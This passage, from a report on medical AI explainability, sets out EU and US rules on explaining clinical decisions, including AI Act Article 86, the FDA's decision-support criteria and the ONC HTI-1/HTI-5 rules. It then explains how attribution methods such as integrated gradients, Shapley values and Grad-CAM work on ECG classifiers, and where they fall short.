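The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These explanations mostly cover what the hospital did. A doctor could explain, without an attribution map, that the software had suggested a diagnosis, that she had checked it against two measurements, and that she had ordered a scan because of the patient's symptoms.

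*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not say this explicitly, but a court could reach the same result by following the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines that will cover the article.

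Before the Act's adoption, AlgoSoc published a commentary on what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. In medicine, Article 86 adds coverage of decisions that a human actually makes. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so a patient would use the GDPR for a fully automated decision. EU or national law can also create exceptions.

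Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. This excludes most diagnostic devices, which are high-risk under Annex I. A provider of an ECG classifier may therefore owe the hospital the full set of high-risk duties while the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

### The ECG patient and the triaged patient

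The patient whose cardiologist read the tracing herself before accepting "right bundle branch block" probably has neither right. He can still use the ordinary right of access in Article 15 to get a copy of his recording, and probably the label and score, since the CJEU treated CK's credit profile as something she could ask to see. If the hospital saved the attribution map in his file, he could arguably ask for that too, but nobody would have to explain it to him.

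The law firm Osborne Clarke has suggested that he might come under Article 86 after all. Annex III covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include ECGs among behavioural biometrics and note that biometric data under the AI Act need not identify anyone. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that Annex III includes systems that infer a patient's health from an ECG, and cites the draft's example of software that infers the stage of a disease from the way a patient walks.

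If the firm is right, many devices that read signals from the body would fall under Article 86, and the restriction to Annex III would matter much less. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and their reference for ECGs is a paper on recognising emotions, so the Commission may not have had routine cardiac diagnosis in mind.

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. Software ranks her as less urgent, a nurse accepts the ranking, and her condition worsens during a three-hour wait. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers emergency triage, and the European Commission gives the example of software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis. Once the high-risk rules for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027, she could ask the hospital what role the software played, which facts about her affected the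 ranking, and whether the nurse considered changing it.

Her position is less certain if the triage software is itself a medical device. One passage in the draft puts triage devices under the Annex I route and leaves Annex III for tools that are not devices. Another says that devices within point 5(d) are "also" high-risk under the Annex I route, which Osborne Clarke takes to mean that both routes apply at once. The wording of Article 86 supports her claim, because it covers systems listed in Annex III regardless of which route made them high-risk. If only the Annex I route applied, she could lose her right to an explanation because the software did more clinical assessment, which would be hard to justify.

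She may also have a better case under the GDPR than the ECG patient. If nurses in a crowded department almost always follow the ranking, the ranking is much like a SCHUFA score. The hospital would then have trouble showing that it was allowed to use the software this way. A patient with chest pain can hardly give considered consent, so the hospital would need a law that permits the use.

Whichever right the patient uses, the hospital can explain only what it knows. Günther and colleagues suggest that it could base its answer on the instructions they want providers to attach to each explanation. Article 86 itself does not require providers to supply these instructions, so a hospital that wants to be able to answer patients would be wise to ask for them before buying the software.

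## What do United States regulators require?

In the United States, software that lets a doctor check the basis of its advice can fall outside medical device law. This exemption does not cover software that reads signals from the body, so an ECG classifier is still a device no matter how well its developer explains it. For devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly asks for information about the product as a whole and does not ask for attribution maps.

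### The exemption for decision support

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took certain kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. One of them is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide about a patient's care. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

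1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostic tests, or any "pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system".
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
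4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

In 2022, the FDA issued guidance explaining how it interpreted the criteria. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The current text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and makes a minor correction to the 6 January version. It is not binding, but it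 shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

### Why an ECG classifier stays a device

Software that measures repeated complexes in an ECG or detects an abnormal rhythm fails the first criterion, even if the waveform comes from another company's FDA-cleared machine. A signal acquisition system measures something in, on or outside the body for a medical purpose, and the FDA gives ECG leads as an example. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and lists the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns.

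The software must meet all four criteria, so meeting the fourth does not make up for failing the first. A developer could add a perfectly faithful attribution map to the bundle branch block classifier without changing its legal status. Replacing the neural network with an interpretable model would not change it either, because even a simple program that measured the QRS complex and applied the published diagnostic criteria would still be analysing a pattern.

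The exclusion covers more than raw voltages. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses five successive RR intervals, the times between one R wave and the next, from a portable heart monitor. It is a device whether it diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, or only flags a possible irregularity and recommends more tests. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from blood tests repeated over 24 hours is also excluded. A single potassium result does not count as a pattern, and routine vital signs taken at separate appointments generally don't either. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements.

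Once a doctor has noted signs of atrial fibrillation on an ECG report, the report is medical information under the second criterion, and software could use that diagnosis to list treatment options without being a device.

I find this line easier to defend for some signals than for others. Few doctors could check a genetic sequence by eye, but a cardiologist can read an ECG herself, so she is better able to review the software's conclusion than many users of exempt software are. But Congress drew the line by type of input, and the agency notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years.

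### Information and recommendations

The second criterion describes the information that exempt software may use instead of signals. The FDA means the kind that professionals exchange when they discuss a patient, such as symptoms, test results and a radiologist's written findings. Accepted medical sources should support the information's relevance to the patient's care.

Under the third criterion, the software may inform a professional's judgment but may not replace or direct it. The criterion allows lists of treatment options, ranked or unranked, but excludes specific diagnoses or directives and advice addressed to patients.

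The main change in 2026 concerns software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, because the software still does not satisfy the third criterion. For example, the FDA would not enforce the rules for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. It would enforce them if the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

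The change does not exempt the ECG classifier from FDA oversight. "Right bundle branch block" is a single diagnosis, but the software reaches it by analysing a waveform, and the guidance states that software that makes a definitive diagnosis from waveform data remains subject to oversight.

### What counts as a basis for review

The fourth criterion is the nearest thing in US device law to a demand for explanation. Soon after the Cures Act, Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether such software could explain itself in terms a doctor can understand. The FDA's current answer asks less of the software itself than that question suggests. It recommends that the developer provide:

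- the intended use, the intended professional users and the patient population;
- the required inputs, with their relevance, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data.

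The first three items are documentation that could be the same for every patient. They let a doctor judge whether the software suits patients like hers. Only the last item varies from case to case. The agency adds that seeing "how the logic was applied for the patient" helps a doctor, for instance by showing how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline. It recommends an adequate plain-language account even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers may also use other approaches that enable independent review.

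One example that passes is a program for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. It uses the patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options such as a breathing test. It shows the doctor a summary of how the algorithm assesses activity, the patient's averages beside those of similar patients, and the number of days with missing step data.

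A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the regulators' requirements, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly states its purpose and intended users. The developer does not adequately disclose the inputs and leaves out details of the training and validation data that a doctor would need to judge whether the results apply more widely. The doctor also has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

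That last objection is the closest the FDA comes to asking for an attribution. A developer could try to answer it by listing SHAP values for the patient's age, breast density and earlier findings. The guidance never mentions attribution maps or SHAP, and it sets no test of faithfulness. But it refers to variables that influenced the recommendation, so a list of variables that only looked sensible to a radiologist would not answer the objection.

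The FDA says that developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. This testing can show that doctors understand the list, but not that the list is faithful. Software that meets all four criteria does not need FDA clearance, so an FDA reviewer may never see the explanation that takes it outside the device rules.

Time pressure can also rule out the exemption. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase in urgent situations. A senator had asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed, in the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024). The 2026 guidance supports its point about automation bias with a 2004 conference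 paper.

A model that forecasts deterioration in intensive care would be a device on several grounds. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses hourly pulse oximetry (blood oxygen readings) and heart rate to alert staff that a patient is getting worse. The FDA says this software fails the first two criteria because it analyses a pattern, and the last two because it gives a specific output for a time-critical decision.

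### What the FDA asks of devices

The decision-support guidance does not cover what must be disclosed about a device. The most direct statement on disclosure is *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles that the FDA issued in June 2024 with Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA. The definition of transparency that includes a device's logic only "when available" comes from these principles.

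The principles cover who needs information, why, what they need, and where, when and how they should receive it. The audiences include patients, hospital administrators and the professionals who use the device. The information includes the device's place in the clinical workflow, its performance, benefits and risks, and known biases or gaps in the data behind it. The regulators encourage manufacturers to design this information around its users and deliver it when users need it, for example through an on-screen warning or a notice after an update. The principles are not binding and contain no recommendation to provide attribution maps.

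In January 2025, the FDA published a more detailed draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device. At the end of 2025 it was still a draft, so it was not in effect and its recommendations may change. The draft covers model description, management of training and test data, validation, labelling, and monitoring after release. It suggests a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits, as one way to inform users.

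The draft does not require attribution maps either, but a company that displayed one would still have to cover it in the description of the user interface requested in the draft. US law also treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, so making exaggerated claims about a map carries much the same risk as under Article 7 of the EU's MDR.

### What authorised devices disclose

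When the FDA authorises a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined these summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, 81.6% did not report the ages of the people studied, and only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. A hospital often could not have used these summaries to find out how well an ECG classifier works in patients over 80.

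*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scores the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Summaries published after the FDA and its partners issued voluntary principles of good machine learning practice in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher than earlier ones.

Both studies measured what the public can read. FDA reviewers see much more than the summary, and manufacturers may also give their customers more. The figures therefore show that outsiders often can't check whether a device was tested in older patients, but the testing may still have been done.

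### The label for predictive tools in health records

A separate federal rule has required something close to a model card, though it does not apply to device manufacturers as such. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

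ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1, published that January. From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and its maintenance plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

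The attributes describe a tool in general. A doctor could use them to find out which patients a sepsis model was trained on, but not why it raised an alert for a particular patient.

ONC later proposed to drop these requirements in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). It still abolishes the source attributes and the risk management duty in full. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

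Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

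A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software. I think their argument is stronger, because a low rate of use at the bedside is weak evidence of a document's value to a purchasing committee. ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weaker than it looks, because software that meets the four Cures Act criteria is outside the FDA's device oversight. For many tools, the discrimination rule will therefore be the only federal safeguard left. Hospitals with enough bargaining power, and enough staff to use the information, can still demand it in their contracts.

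### How the US and EU demands compare

The EU and the US regulate the ECG classifier in fairly similar ways. Both treat it as a medical device and focus on its purpose, performance and limits, and neither clearly requires an attribution map. The EU's requirements will have more legal force if the current revision keeps them, because Article 13 of the AI Act would oblige the provider to make the output interpretable to the hospital. The FDA's transparency principles are voluntary, although the agency can ask for more evidence when it reviews a particular device.

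US and EU rules differ more for software that does not analyze signals. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure from a patient's record can avoid FDA regulation if it meets the four criteria, which include clearly explaining the basis for its recommendations. In the EU, Rule 11 of the MDR would generally require a notified body to review the same program, however well its developer explained it. An American developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to explain such a program, but less reason to expect a regulator to check whether the explanation is true.

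The US federal rules described here cover what developers tell regulators, hospitals and professionals. They do not give patients a right to an explanation, which patients can sometimes demand under the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act.

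## How do attribution methods explain a prediction from a clinical signal?

Attribution methods differ in how they calculate each measurement's importance. For a recording *x*, the network produces a score *f*(*x*) for a label such as right bundle branch block, and *x*ᵢ is one of the recording's 60,000 voltages. Some methods calculate how sensitive the score is to a small change in *x*ᵢ. Others remove parts of the recording and run the network again. Most of them need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory one for a heartbeat.

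### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the slope of the score with respect to one voltage. A steep slope means that a small change in that voltage would change the score a lot. Software can compute all 60,000 slopes in a single backward pass, which works through the network from the output back to the inputs.

Gradients are misleading where a model's score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the function's only input. The same could happen with an ECG classifier whose score has levelled off for a very wide QRS complex. Its gradient map would then assign the least importance to the QRS complex, even though that is the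 strongest evidence for the prediction.

Deleting an input and rerunning the network does not always reveal the input's importance. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The double peak of right bundle branch block appears in ECG leads V1 and V2, so erasing V1 alone might leave the score unchanged.

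### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets around flat regions by adding up slopes along a path. It starts from a baseline recording *x*′ and turns it gradually into the patient's recording:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

The input is the baseline when α is 0 and the patient's recording when α is 1. In practice, the software averages the slopes at evenly spaced points between the two, then multiplies that average by the patient's voltage minus the baseline voltage. For the one-input function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

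The attributions always sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. If the classifier's score is 0.83 for the patient and 0.03 for the baseline, the 60,000 attributions add up to 0.80. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check it. This check can detect a badly approximated integral, but countless other ways of dividing up 0.80 would also pass it.

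Because of the first factor in the formula, a baseline of zero gives any ECG voltage near zero an attribution near zero, however the network uses it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the same problem in photographs, where dark objects don't show up in the map when the baseline is black. On an ECG, most of the PR interval lies close to zero. A network could detect atrioventricular block from that interval and the map would still be faint there, like the dummy map that followed the height of the signal.

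The same attribution method can produce different maps in different software packages. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) trained a network to separate right bundle branch block from healthy ECGs and computed integrated gradients with two packages, using a zero baseline and 50 steps in both. Over 443 test recordings, the two packages' rankings of the voltages by attribution had an average correlation of −0.14, and only one package highlighted the M-shaped complex in the example they show. Four simpler methods gave identical maps in both packages, so the discrepancy seems to come from how the packages implement integrated gradients. A provider's instructions for use therefore do not fully specify the map if they name only the method.

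### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost or gain among players. Here the players are parts of the recording. Let *N* be the set of all *n* parts and *v*(*S*) the network's score when only the parts in *S* are present. The Shapley value of part *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ over all *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

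The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly a given set of parts comes before part *i*. The second is how much the score rises when *i* joins that set. So the formula adds the parts one at a time, in every order, and averages how much each one raises the score.

Suppose a developer divides one heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave. Adding P never changes the score, so it gets a Shapley value of 0. The other scores, which are invented, depend on how the developer fills in the missing segments:

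| Segments present | Score with a flat line in the gaps | Score with an average healthy shape in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither QRS nor T | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| QRS only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| T only | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| QRS and T | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the flat line as the baseline, adding QRS before T raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70, a gain of 0.60. Adding it after T raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70. Each order accounts for half the orderings, so the Shapley value of QRS is the average of the two gains, 0.65. T adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the score for the original signal (0.90) and the score for the baseline (0.10).

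When the healthy shape fills the gaps, the QRS complex and the T wave each add 0.40 whether they come first or second, so each now gets 0.40. The patient and the network are the same and the arithmetic is correct in both cases, but a cardiologist reading the first map would focus on the QRS complex, while the second map gives the T wave equal weight.

Developers often justify Shapley values by their uniqueness. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proves that only one set of attributions has three properties. The attributions sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. But the proof assumes that the scores for incomplete inputs are already defined. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*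 (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers define those scores in several ways that produce very different attributions, and concludes that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

An attribution method can use a single baseline, as in the table, average over many baselines drawn from real data, or average the model's output over real cases that match the patient on the parts still present. The third option never creates an impossible input, but it can give credit to a feature the model ignores because that feature tends to accompany one the model uses. In a simple diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs, Sundararajan and Najmi found that the other seven still received non-zero attributions. The third option also fails when measurements are so exact that no other patient shares any of this patient's voltages. Fixing any one voltage then leaves only this patient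 to average over, so every voltage gets the same attribution.

A calculation that takes less compute is sometimes also called a Shapley value. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) replaces each of six ECG segments with zeros in turn, divides the fall in the predicted probability by the segment's duration, and calls the result a "Shapley value density". This method is usually called occlusion. It measures only the effect of removing a segment from the complete recording, while a Shapley value also includes the segment's effect in every smaller combination of segments. For the beat with a flat line in the gaps, occlusion gives 0.70 for QRS and 0.20 for T before the division by duration, which adds up to 0.90 when the total to explain is 0.80.

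### Estimating Shapley values

Three segments need only eight runs of the network, one for each combination. But 60,000 separate voltages have 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so every practical method gives only an estimate.

Shapley sampling draws some orderings at random and averages over those. Even a single ordering of 60,000 voltages takes about 60,000 runs, so grouping the voltages into segments saves a great deal of time. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the orderings with a regression. It runs the network on a sample of combinations and fits the scores with a sum, φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ, where *z*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if not. A combination of *s* parts gets this weight in the fit:

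(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* parts from *n*. With these weights, a fit to all the combinations gives the exact Shapley values. For the three-segment beat, every partial combination has a weight of one third, and the fit returns 0, 0.65 and 0.15 again.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging the model's output over the likely values of the missing parts of the input, given the parts present. Because this is hard to compute, they suggest treating the parts as independent and filling the gaps from the training data. For an ECG, this means joining one patient's QRS complex to another patient's T wave, perhaps recorded at a different heart rate.

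DeepLIFT is much faster because it needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the patient's recording and on a reference recording, then works back through the layers to divide the difference between the two outputs among the input values. For each unit, it uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, Δ*y*/Δ*x*, instead of the slope at one point. This ratio can be large even where the slope is zero, so DeepLIFT can still assign contributions when a score has levelled off. The contributions sum to the difference in output, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe the method as a fast approximation of Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every input, because its result depends on how each network is built.

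Both fast approaches can use many baselines. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT results over a set of them, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). GradientSHAP does roughly the same for integrated gradients, and *Time to Focus* (2022), a comparison of methods for time series, calls the two very similar. Averaging makes the map less dependent on one unusual baseline, but someone still has to choose the set. The map may well differ depending on whether the baselines come from healthy volunteers or other cardiac patients.

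Methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, as it might if a network required both a wide QRS complex and a broad S wave. The inputs are 1 and 3, and each has a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the score. The Shapley value gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the score at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

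### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the raw input. It suits convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along the signal. Each detector *k* produces a feature map *A*ₖ(*t*), a record of how strongly its pattern is present at each position *t*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for photographs, and for a signal with *Z* positions it has two steps:

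αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σₜ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*t*)

*L*(*t*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*t*))

Here *y* is the raw score for the label before the network converts it to a probability. The first step averages the slopes to measure how much each detector matters for this label. The second adds up the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and discards negative values, so *L*(*t*) contains only evidence for the label.

Grad-CAM has the advantage of requiring no baseline, but its map is coarse because late layers have far fewer positions than the input. If a network has reduced a 10-second recording from 5,000 time steps to 50 positions, each position covers 200 milliseconds, which is longer than a QRS complex. Many ECG networks also merge the twelve leads in their first layer. A Grad-CAM map from such a network can point to a moment in the beat but not to a lead, so displaying it over V1 alone would falsely suggest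 that it is specific to that lead.

### Methods built for time series

Most of these methods started with images or tables and treat each time step as a separate feature. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, argue that this throws away the context, since a peak is only a peak because of the values on either side. Their method, Dynamask, learns a mask with a value *m* between 0 and 1 for each measurement. Where *m* is 1 the measurement stays as it was, and where *m* is 0 the average of its neighbours, μ, takes its place:

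new value = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × μ

The software adjusts the mask to keep the network's output as close as possible to the original while leaving only a chosen fraction of the recording, say 10%, untouched. Unlike a Shapley value, the resulting explanation identifies a small part of the recording that is enough to preserve the prediction. If leads V1 and V2 carry the same evidence, the mask can keep one and drop the other, so the cardiologist should not conclude that the network ignored the dropped lead.

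Dynamask averages over a window instead of using a fixed baseline, and the width of that window plays a similar role. A window of 20 milliseconds would blur the sharp QRS spike but leave a slow T wave almost unchanged. The mask could then label the T wave unimportant only because the averaging had barely altered it.

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduces TimeX, which is designed to avoid feeding damaged recordings to the original network. TimeX trains a second model, called a surrogate, alongside a mask generator. For each recording, the generator produces a probability that each measurement belongs in the explanation, and TimeX converts these probabilities into a yes-or-no mask. The surrogate starts as a copy of part of the original network and learns to work from the masked recording.

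Training rewards the surrogate for behaving like the original. If the original network represents two patients' recordings as similar, the surrogate should represent their masked versions as similar too. For a batch of *N* recordings, the penalty is:

(1/*N*²) Σᵢⱼ [*D*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) − *D*ᴱ(*z*ᵢᴱ, *z*ⱼᴱ)]²

*D* measures how similar two of the original network's internal representations *z* are, and the terms marked E are their counterparts in the surrogate. Other terms make the surrogate's predictions follow the original's, and favour connected stretches over scattered points. TimeX also groups similar explanations around "landmarks", so a developer can see which patterns recur across patients.

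The resulting map describes what the surrogate relies on, and it describes the original network only to the extent that the two work alike. This is a particularly clear example of Leonelli's complaint about post-hoc methods. Queen and colleagues accept this limitation because they think the alternative, running a network on inputs unlike any it was trained on, produces unreliable maps. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls the same problem with unfamiliar inputs a critical flaw of methods that mask or replace parts of a signal.

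### No natural blank

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it is a valid picture with nothing in it. But to a cardiologist, a flat ECG means a detached electrode or a heart that has stopped. A pulse or potassium level of zero is an even worse stand-in for "no information". *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes a vector of zeros as standard practice but potentially misleading. When developers have rescaled the data so that zero is the average, as in the wearable ECG study, a zero baseline represents a typical value rather than an absence of information.

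Hospital records pose a further problem because staff take measurements at irregular times. The ideal baseline for a blood test would be "nobody did this test", but a model that takes a list of events as input has no entry for a test that never happened. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) found no way to express that baseline and used the median value of each variable instead. Its maps therefore show the effect of a potassium result differing from the median, but not the effect of a doctor having ordered the test.

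Other fills avoid some of the damage. *CoLaX* (2026) draws a straight line across each missing segment so that the edges don't create artificial spikes. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026), an engineering study, computes integrated gradients for the same sensors with three baselines: all zeros, each sensor's fluctuations without its average level, and its average level without the fluctuations. On an ECG, the last two baselines would separate the shape of the beat from a vertical shift of the whole tracing, which could help a cardiologist who suspects that the network is reacting to a drifting electrode.

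Testing does not always identify the best baseline. The clinical study chose the median because it gave more faithful maps with every method it adapted. But *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical processes, found that zero and average baselines scored about equally on faithfulness. It also notes that maps from different baselines may not be correlated, and recommends reporting the baseline with the map. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that developers start by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a cardiologist, the natural comparison is often a normal beat, and a display could be labelled "compared with an average healthy ECG".

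### Neighbouring measurements carry the same information

In an ECG sampled 500 times a second, successive voltages are nearly equal. A 100-millisecond QRS complex covers 50 samples in each of 12 leads, or 600 voltages that all record the same event. A network can get the same information from many of them, so how much it relies on each one depends partly on chance during training.

Attribution methods can give different explanations for two networks that always make the same predictions. In an ECG, lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, because the machine calculates it that way. A network that uses lead III would therefore agree on every ECG with an otherwise identical network that subtracts lead I from lead II. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values would highlight lead III for the first network and leads I and II for the second.

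*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests a similar case with two time steps, where the second is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second step. Another adds a term that includes the first step but always equals zero on real data. Under the paper's criterion, models that agree on all real data should get the same attributions, so the first step should get zero in both. None of the eight methods tested, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, gave the first step zero attribution in the second model.

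Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose. The second model does include the first time step, so its output would change if a burst of electrical noise broke the usual relation between neighbouring voltages. A developer checking how a network handles bad recordings would want to know this. The same reasoning hardly applies to lead III, because the machine calculates it from other leads, which keeps the relation fixed.

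### When the evidence is a rhythm or a frequency

The evidence for a prediction from a signal may be the time between two events or the speed of an oscillation, which has no single location the way a dog in a photograph does. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network by hand to separate waves of about 1 cycle per second from waves of about 4. They knew exactly how it worked because they gave it one filter that passed slow waves and another that passed fast ones. An integrated-gradients map over time highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave but did not clearly explain the decision. A map over frequencies showed a single peak, at 1 cycle per second for the slow wave and at 4 for the fast one.

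To make such a map, they convert the signal *x* into another description, *z* = *T*(*x*), such as its frequencies, and apply integrated gradients to *z*. For descriptions made of ordinary real numbers, the formula is:

IGᵢ = (*z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*T*⁻¹(*z*′ + α(*z* − *z*′))) / ∂*z*ᵢ] dα

*T*⁻¹ turns the description back into a signal, so the network stays the same, and the attributions still sum to the change in output. Frequencies need complex numbers, so they derive an extended version of the method to handle them. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) reports the same contrast using a different method, with relevance spread almost evenly over time but concentrated on the informative frequencies.

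Someone still has to choose how to describe the signal, and a bad choice hides the evidence again. Frequencies would suit a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, but a single early heartbeat is easier to find on the time axis. Current software gives developers little help with this choice. Peter and colleagues counted 51 explanation methods in the six packages they reviewed, and only one could produce maps over frequencies.

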